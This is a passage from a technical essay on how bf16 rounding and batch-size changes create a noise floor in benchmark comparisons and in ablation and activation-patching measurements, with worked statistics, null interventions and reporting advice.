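
They also used the floor to locate an approximation in their method. The method reads some spans of consecutive passages and others of passages taken at regular intervals. Replacing the consecutive spans of an older method of the same kind with their own changed 6 of 229 answers, about as many as changing the batch size alone. Replacing the interval spans changed 46, so the approximation is in those spans.

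### Why both checks are necessary

The noise floor shows whether a different batch size could have produced a gain on these questions, while McNemar's test shows whether the gain is likely to hold on other questions of the same kind.

Rounding changes some answers in any comparison, and the significance test counts those changes among the wins and losses. If the changes are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the test already allows for them. In the 225-question example, the test is also the stricter check, because even three wins and no losses would give a p-value of 0.25.

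The test can't detect a setting that pushes results in one direction. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team measures a logit margin on 10,000 prompts and that its changes have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average is then

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.002,$$

so an average change of 0.01 is five standard errors from zero. If the two groups ran at different batch sizes, and one of those sizes raises the margin by 0.01 on average, the team would get a highly significant result with no real effect. Only a measurement of the floor, or matched batch sizes, would reveal the problem.

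### Combining numerical variation with other errors

Wang's decomposition separates the variation due to the choice of questions from the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question. It also applies to the difference between two models, $D = A - B$. To show the numerical part separately, let $x$ be the question, $\kappa$ the configuration (including batch size and number format) and $\epsilon$ the random seed for sampling tokens. Then

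$$\mathrm{Var}[D] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}[D \mid x]\big)}_{\text{choice of questions}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\kappa(\mathrm{E}[D \mid x,\kappa])\big]}_{\text{numerical variation}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_{x,\kappa}\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon(D \mid x,\kappa)\big]}_{\text{token sampling}}.$$

Greedy decoding removes the variation that comes from sampling tokens. Using a single configuration only hides the numerical variation, because the result still depends on which configuration the team used.

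The numerical term may not shrink as the team adds questions. With random sampling, each question gets its own random draws, so independent errors tend to cancel in the average. But a configuration applies to every question in the run and can shift many scores in the same direction. Wang makes the same point about the random seed used to train a model. A team should therefore compare both the overall score and individual answers across configurations.

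If the changes look independent from question to question, the individual results give a much more precise estimate of the variation than the total scores do. Wang simulates five runs of 100 questions with random answers. The variance estimate based on the five total scores has about 500 times the sampling variance of the one based on the individual results.

Results for each question also make comparisons between models more sensitive. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models near 50 percent accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach significance if the team ignores that both models answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points. If the models sample their answers, averaging many answers per question lowers it further, to between 2 and 4 points.

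Numerical variation makes a paired comparison less sensitive because it adds disagreements unrelated to which model is better. In the invented example with 15 wins and 6 losses, suppose that running both methods in fp32 removed three wins and three losses, leaving 12 and 3. The net gain would still be nine, but the p-value would fall from 0.08 to about 0.04.

### Why an identical run adds nothing

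Once a greedy run has passed its identity control, further runs only copy its result. If the score is $A$ in each of $K$ runs, averaging them leaves the variance unchanged:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A\right] = \mathrm{Var}[A].$$

Averaging $K$ independent runs divides the variance from random sampling by $K$. Applying that formula to identical runs makes the error bar too small.

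Adding up results from repeated runs of the same comparison can make weak evidence look overwhelming. If a team gets 15 wins and 6 losses in each of ten runs, the totals are 150 wins and 60 losses. McNemar's test on these totals gives a p-value below one in a million, although the team still has only 21 distinct disagreements.

Adding new questions reduces the uncertainty about how well the result generalises, and can reverse a conclusion. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no loss of accuracy from their fine-tuning method on 160 questions, but a loss of 2.9 points on the full set of 1,319 (p = 0.02). Repeated runs help reduce the error from token sampling if the temperature is above zero and the seeds differ. Averaging over configurations that round differently can reduce the numerical part of the error.

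### What to report about the configuration

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the measurement and to judge whether the floor applies to the published result. At a minimum, a report should state:

- the model version and the number formats of its weights, arithmetic and logits, including whether fp32 runs used TF32;
- the type and number of GPUs, and how the model was divided among them;
- the inference engine and its version, the attention kernel, and any batch-invariant mode;
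- the batch size, how the program formed its batches, and whether it reused stored results from earlier requests;
- the lengths of the prompts, the side and width of the padding, and the token limit;
- the decoding rule, with the temperature and seeds if the model sampled its tokens;
- the reference configuration for the floor, the settings that the team changed, and the number of items in each comparison;
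- the result of the identity control, the distribution of the differences, and the number of answers that changed in each direction.

Kübler and colleagues give much of the software and hardware information in two sentences, reporting that they ran the models in bf16 across eight H100 GPUs with vLLM 0.10.0 and version 0.4.8 of a standard evaluation program. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say that a flip rate means little without the sequence length and batch size, and Khan and Kumar R recommend naming the shape that defines the reference.

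## Effects of single model components below the floor

Studies of model internals often interpret smaller changes than benchmark studies do. A researcher who removes one attention head out of several hundred may want to explain a shift of a few hundredths of a logit. Changing the batch can shift a logit by more than that, so she needs a way to tell whether the shift came from removing the head or from a change in the batch.

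### How patching and ablation measure an effect

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's output with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the component carries information about the landmark. She repeats this for each component she wants to test.

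Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the comparison leaves out components that only handle the language or the type of sentence. Ablation is less selective because it removes everything the component contributes. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

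Removing an important component can have only a small measured effect. Some models have backup heads that take over part of the work when a researcher removes another head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 0.06 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.018. The measured effect of an important component can therefore be close to the noise floor.

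Researchers also test many components in a single search. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest search, which removes each attention head in turn and keeps those whose removal lowers performance most. Large models have thousands of heads, and ranking them this way always produces a top five, even if every measured effect is noise.

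### A small difference between large rounded numbers

Because an ablation effect combines four rounded logits, rounding can even reverse its sign, as in this invented example:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, exact | 20.06 | 17.07 | 2.99 |
| Head removed, exact | 20.07 | 17.13 | 2.94 |
| Clean, bf16 | 20.000 | 17.125 | 2.875 |
| Head removed, bf16 | 20.125 | 17.125 | 3.000 |

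In exact arithmetic, removing the head lowers the margin by 0.05. In bf16 it seems to raise the margin by 0.125, so the head appears to reduce the margin for "Paris" instead of increasing it. The example rounds each logit only once, at the end, whereas a real model also rounds its activations in every layer.

The code used to edit attention weights can itself change a model's output. Fast "fused" attention kernels never write out the full matrix of attention weights, so editing those weights requires a plainer "eager" version. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* compared the two versions and found that they agreed in fp32 but not in bf16. In bf16, the largest change in any logit averaged 2.08, about seven times the change from batching in the same study, and the chosen token differed on 8.0 percent of prompts. If a bf16 experiment uses fused attention for the clean run and eager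 attention for the ablated run, the switch could easily hide the effect of a single head.

### The argument against reporting effects below the floor

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A researcher infers a component's effect from the difference between a run with the component and a run without it.
2. The result of each run contains a rounding error that depends on how the program did the computation.
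3. Changing only the batch, with the component in place both times, moves the measured quantity as much as removing the component did.
4. A difference of this size can therefore appear even if the component has no effect.
5. So the measurement gives no good reason to attribute the difference to the component.

The conclusion concerns only what the evidence can show. The component may well have an effect of the measured size, or a larger one that rounding has partly hidden.

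One reply is that the researcher can run both versions at the same batch shape, so the batch can't explain the difference between them. To see why this doesn't settle the matter, let $\Delta$ be the true effect and $\hat\Delta$ the measured one. Then

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{ablated}},$$

where the two $e$ terms are the rounding errors of the two runs. At a fixed shape, the program adds numbers in the same order both times. But removing the head changes the numbers themselves, and later layers round the new numbers differently, so the two errors need not cancel. Repeating the pair only reproduces the same error.

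Fujisawa's *Finite Interaction Lens* (2026) makes this point about measurements of how two interventions interact. It adds that ranking effects near the floor requires either a more precise reference or a verified bound on the error. According to Fujisawa, Baligar's *Float32-Induced Distortion in Activation Patching* (2026) identifies floating-point floors in such measurements and argues for higher-precision references.

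The third premise is the hardest to establish, because changing the batch shape may not change the result by the same amount as rounding error does in an ablation. If the errors of any two runs are independent and equally large, the floor has the right size, because comparing two batch shapes involves two such errors, as does comparing a clean run with an ablated one. But if removing the head barely changes the later activations, the clean and ablated runs may round most numbers the same way. Much of the error then cancels, and the floor for the margin is too high for the effect.

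The researcher can test whether batching explains a head's effect by measuring that effect at several batch shapes. Suppose the margin moves by 0.1 between batch sizes, but the head's effect is 0.05 at batch size 1, 0.04 at 8 and 0.06 at 32. Batching then shifts the clean and ablated margins by nearly the same amount, so it can't explain the effect. If the effect were instead 0.05, −0.08 and 0.11, she would have no basis for interpreting the first value.

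Even a stable result across batch shapes doesn't rule out an error that all of them share, such as one from rounding the weights.

### Rounding in a study of model merging

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, found that an internal measurement in bf16 was mostly rounding error. Zhu studied model merging, in which a developer fine-tunes a model separately for two tasks and adds both sets of weight changes to the original model. The merged model's activations can differ from the sum of the two changes' separate effects, and Zhu wanted to know how much of this interference each layer creates.

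To measure it, Zhu passed the same input $h$ through four versions of a layer: the original ($F^{00}$), one with the changes for task A ($F^{A0}$), one with those for task B ($F^{0B}$), and one with both ($F^{AB}$). The interference is

$$G = F^{AB}(h) - F^{A0}(h) - F^{0B}(h) + F^{00}(h).$$

If the two changes have exactly additive effects, $G$ is zero. The four outputs mostly cancel in this calculation, so rounding errors can make up much of what remains.

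Zhu concludes that 75 to 90 percent of the bf16 value of $G$ came from rounding the weights. When Zhu recomputed $G$ in fp32 from the same inputs, it shrank to between 14 and 23 percent of its bf16 size. In bf16, Zhu's summary of the size of $G$ across all layers had looked like a constant of the model, because it was between 0.0101 and 0.0116 in each of twelve combinations of tasks and prompts.

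The direction of $G$ was mostly rounding as well. The cosine similarity between the bf16 and fp32 versions had a median of 0.15 to 0.24, where 1 would mean the same direction. These values closely match the ratio of the two sizes, which is what one would expect if the bf16 version were the fp32 version plus an unrelated error at right angles to it. In that case the squared lengths add:

$$\lVert G_{\text{bf16}}\rVert^2 = \lVert G_{\text{fp32}}\rVert^2 + \lVert \text{error}\rVert^2.$$

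Rounding would then account for about 95 to 98 percent of the squared length.

Zhu's repeatability check required four runs with identical weights to match to the last bit. Such a check can't detect rounding errors, because identical runs have identical errors, which cancel exactly. The actual measurement used four different sets of weights, whose errors didn't cancel.

Zhu also reports that comparisons between conditions remain valid, because the rounding error is about the same in each and cancels on subtraction. The figures only partly support this. In bf16, no condition exceeded another by more than about 15 percent, but in fp32 one pair of tasks had 1.81 to 1.90 times as much interference as the other. Differences would shrink in this way if the squared lengths of the error and the true effect add. With an error of 0.0100, for example, true sizes of 0.0020 and 0.0038 would appear as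 0.0102 and 0.0107. The order is right, but the difference is less than a third of its true size. Zhu computed all the causal results in fp32.

This is strong evidence that an internal difference measured in bf16 can be almost entirely rounding error and still look like a real effect, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary head ablation, which computes a difference from two results instead of four and does not change the weights.

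### Large effects survive coarse arithmetic

Rounding matters less for a component whose effect is far larger than those of the other components. As with token flips, rounding cannot change the order of two effects if the gap between them is more than twice the largest error in either.

Fujisawa tested this rule on a model that answers questions about images. For each of 16 images and each of five groups of output words, Fujisawa looked for the strongest interaction between two interventions among 49 combinations of their strengths. The coarsest arithmetic gave the same combination as fp32 in all 80 cases. The gap met the condition in 75 of them, and the median gap was about 38 times the required size. Only part of one layer used the coarse arithmetic, so a model that runs entirely in bf16 would have larger errors.

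Large effects are stable under other kinds of error too. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) scored the heads of Llama-3.1-70B by full patching and by a faster approximation. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.983, and the top 20 heads overlapped by 95 percent. But the rank correlation, which weights every position equally, was only 0.60. A few large effects dominate the ordinary correlation, while the many heads with effects near zero easily swap places in the ranking. These errors came from the approximation, but rounding errors should affect a ranking the same way. A paper can therefore identify the top heads correctly but have little evidence for the order of the rest.

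### Averaging over prompts

The most serious objection to the argument is that researchers usually report an average over many prompts, and an average can reveal effects well below the noise floor for a single prompt.

Averaging over many prompts can recover an effect smaller than the rounding step. Suppose removing an attention head lowers a logit by 0.05, and neighboring bf16 values are 0.125 apart at that logit's size. If the exact logits are spread evenly between those values, the stored logit falls by 0.125 on about 40 percent of prompts and stays the same on the others. The average fall is $0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.05$, although no single prompt shows that value.

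Let the rounding error in the effect have mean $b$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If errors on different prompts are independent, the error in the average over $n$ prompts is about

$$b \pm \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Adding prompts shrinks the second term but leaves $b$ unchanged. The objection therefore holds if the errors are independent and $b$ is zero or much smaller than the effect.

### A threshold for 336 heads

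Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers with 14 heads each, or 336 heads. Suppose a researcher removes each one and averages its effect on a logit margin over 200 prompts. For the rounding error on one prompt, she can use the standard deviation of 0.084 that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured when they batched this model in bf16. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the standard error of each average is

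$$\frac{0.084}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.006.$$

For one head chosen in advance, an effect above 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.012 logits, would pass the usual 5 percent test. If none of the 336 heads had any effect, about 17 would still pass because of rounding. The largest of the 336 rounding errors would typically be around 0.017 to 0.019 logits.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance level equally among all the tests. Each head therefore has to pass at $0.05/336 \approx 0.00015$, which requires an effect of 3.79 standard errors.

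| Format | Standard deviation for one prompt | Standard error over 200 prompts | Threshold for one head | Threshold for all 336 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.084 | 0.0059 | 0.012 | 0.0225 |
| fp16 | 0.0105 | 0.00074 | 0.0015 | 0.0028 |
| fp32 | 0.000012 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000017 | 0.0000032 |

The researcher would need about 1,000 prompts to resolve an effect of 0.01 logits in bf16, but her 200 prompts are more than enough in fp16.

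The correction remains valid when the errors of different heads are correlated, as they are here because every head is compared with the same clean run. If rounding raises the average margin of that run by 0.01, all 336 measured effects rise by 0.01 and their order stays the same. A small positive effect in almost every head may therefore come from rounding in the clean run.

These thresholds cover only numerical error. A head's true effect also varies from prompt to prompt, often by much more than the numerical error. If the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across prompts, the threshold for 336 heads rises to about 0.14, and removing the rounding error would lower it by only about 1 percent. An ordinary significance test on the individual prompts already accounts for independent rounding errors, as it does for changed benchmark answers. Rounding is therefore a serious problem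 here mainly for claims about single prompts and for errors that don't average out.

### Errors that do not average out

Averaging over prompts reduces rounding error only for signed effects. Some studies average absolute changes, the lengths of vectors, or measures of distance between probability distributions. None of these can be negative, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. If the rounding error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.084, its average absolute value is about 0.067, however many prompts the researcher adds. Errors don't cancel in Zhu's interference measure either, because it summarises the size of a vector.

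Errors within one text may also be correlated, because rounding errors in the cached attention data carry over to later tokens. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) attributes the differences between fp16 generation with and without a cache to such errors, but only inferred this after patching the models' hidden states failed to remove the divergence. If errors do carry over this way, 100 tokens from one text may contain far fewer than 100 independent errors. Prompts built from a single template may have a similar problem, because their activations are so similar.

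*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows how a biased measurement can persist as the data grow. The study examined sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features from a model's activations. Researchers usually remove a feature at the token where it is most active and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. Noël trained six dictionaries from the same starting point and found that the same feature was often most active at different tokens in different dictionaries.

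When each dictionary used its own tokens, 7.6 percent of the variance in one model and 11.9 percent in another seemed to come from disagreement between dictionaries about particular features. With shared tokens, these shares fell to 0.0 and 2.4 percent. When Noël used four times as much text, the share of features for which two dictionaries yielded the same token fell from 18.1 to 13.9 percent. This bias came from the choice of token, not from rounding, but averaging over more data fails to remove it for the same reason it fails to remove $b$.

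### Null interventions

A researcher can check whether $b$ is close to zero by using a null intervention, which follows the same steps as the real one but should leave the result unchanged. Different null interventions test different parts of the procedure.

| Null intervention | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Replace a component's output with the same output from the same run | Whether the code for the intervention changes anything by itself |
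| Replace it with the output for the same prompt from another batch size | Rounding in the saved activations |
| Add a mask of zeros to the attention scores, or reorder the neurons in a layer | Rounding from a different kernel or order of addition |
| Shift stored activations by half a grid step | How much the rounding of stored values contributes to the difference |

The intervention in the first row should give exactly zero. If it does, the code works, but the result can't be used to estimate the size of the rounding error, because no later number has changed. The interventions in the other rows change the rounding without changing the component's role.

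*Refinement Symmetry in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) tested a mask of zeros on eight clips. Adding zero to an attention score shouldn't matter, but the software used a different attention path when given a mask. The logits with and without the mask were bit-identical in fp32 but differed on all eight clips in bf16, by up to about 1.1 percent. Every effect measured in an ablation that needs such a mask would include this difference.

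A researcher also has to decide in advance what counts as passing. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) notes that a change that is exact in algebra may not be exact in bf16 or fp16. It separates audits that require exactly zero error from those that allow error below a declared threshold. Reordering neurons, for example, needs a threshold because it changes the order of addition.

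The half-step shift comes from Zhu, who applied it to the four stored results and calculated how much it could change their combined difference. Zhu used this amount as the floor and marked any layer whose measurement fell below it as uninterpretable. In one early version, the floor was zero because fp32 had rounded away the small shifts. A floor of exactly zero from this method is therefore a reason to check first that the shifts are still there.

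The null intervention should use the same prompts, batch shape and averaging as the real experiment. In the example with 200 prompts, the average null effect should be within about 0.012 logits of zero. If it is 0.03, the errors are not centred on zero, and adding prompts won't remove the bias. Even if the average is within range, a bias of 0.005 would usually go unnoticed, so the researcher should not interpret effects as small as the biases her null test could have missed.

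Controls that use random components or random values can damage the model, so they are not null interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) put random activations into randomly chosen heads on 32 arithmetic word problems. The output distributions changed by an average of 0.40 on a measure whose maximum is either 0.69 or 1, depending on the base of the logarithm. Researchers can use such a control to test whether a chosen set of heads matters more than an arbitrary one, but not to measure how much of an effect comes from rounding.

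### Errors that finer arithmetic does not fix

An ablation can have no rounding problem and still measure the wrong thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found a mistake of this kind in existing code for GPT-2 small. An attention layer places the outputs of its heads side by side and multiplies the result by a matrix that mixes them. To remove one head, a program has to zero that head's output before this multiplication. The faulty code zeroed a block of the same size after the multiplication, when each number could already contain contributions from all the heads.

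On a task where the model had to repeat a word from a short list, the faulty and correct methods gave almost unrelated effects for the 144 heads, with a correlation of 0.057 and no overlap between their top five heads. In a smaller model the correlation was 0.001. A rerun of the whole analysis gave exactly the same results, so it didn't reveal the fault. An fp32 rerun wouldn't have helped either, because the faulty method would still have measured the wrong quantity.

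With the correct method, the study used half of the examples to select the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to measure those effects again. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads, none of which had an average effect as large as the selected heads. Random sets from the same layers averaged 0.051. The 0.412 effect is far above the rounding thresholds in the 336-head example, although that example used another model and measured a logit margin.

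The order of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. If independent errors had determined the order, the agreement would have been much lower. But a constant bias would appear in both halves, so testing on new prompts cannot replace a null intervention.

The five heads had a larger effect on the copying task than on arithmetic, but the difference was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). With 500 examples, the difference shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The selected heads matter for copying, but the evidence that their effect is specific to copying is weak.

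The limit is coarser for searches that measure accuracy. Bair and colleagues used 100 problems from each of two benchmarks to find heads for maths and programming. If numerical differences alone changed 2 percent of answers in random directions, accuracy on 100 problems would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Among 1,000 heads with no effect, the largest apparent drop would then be around 5 points. On the full benchmarks, removing the selected heads, as few as five at a time, lowered performance by up to 60 percent. Rounding can't plausibly explain a drop of that size, but it could explain why a head with a two-point drop ranks above one with a one-point drop.

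### What to report instead

When an effect is below the threshold, the researcher can report an upper bound. Suppose one of the 336 heads has an average effect of 0.010 logits in bf16. With the Bonferroni correction, the interval is

$$0.010 \pm 0.0225,$$

or roughly −0.013 to 0.033. She can't say whether the head raises or lowers the margin, but she can say that any effect larger than about 0.033 logits is unlikely, as far as numerical error is concerned. For a published bound, she should calculate the standard error from the effects on individual prompts, which also covers how much the true effect varies, and then allow for any bias that the null intervention could have missed.

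If the bound is too wide to be useful, the effect can accurately be described as "not resolved". "No effect" is a stronger claim, which backup heads can make wrong even when the arithmetic is exact. The results table can still include the measured value if the threshold is listed next to it, so that readers don't mistake the lower part of a ranking for a finding.

The best option is often to rerun the experiment in fp32. The weights of a model with half a billion parameters take up about 2 gigabytes in fp32, and the researcher can limit the rerun to the clean run and the heads near the threshold. An effect that keeps its size in fp32 is unlikely to come from bf16 rounding. If it disappears, the bf16 result was probably an artefact.

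Fujisawa's results also favour the simple approach. Fujisawa's method reuses the same rounded intermediate results in several runs so that their errors cancel. This reduced the mean squared error by 94 percent compared with a control that had the same nominal budget for bf16 arithmetic, but using more precise arithmetic in every run reduced it further in about the same time.

The rerun has to use full fp32, not TF32. According to PyTorch's documentation, TF32 is off by default for matrix multiplication and on for convolutions, but a program can change both settings. Multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix should return the same numbers, but with TF32 on it can change them, so this multiplication is a quick null intervention for checking the setting.

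Even fp32 may be too coarse for very small effects. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) looked for attention matrices in which a certain gap is exactly zero. In fp32, matrices with a true gap of zero gave values of up to $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, as large as the smallest real gaps in the study. In double precision, which carries about sixteen significant digits, the same matrices gave values below $3 \times 10^{-16}$. Only the final calculation used double precision, and the models still computed their attention in fp32. A researcher whose activations are precise enough can therefore sometimes resolve an effect by repeating only the subtraction in higher precision, without rerunning the model.
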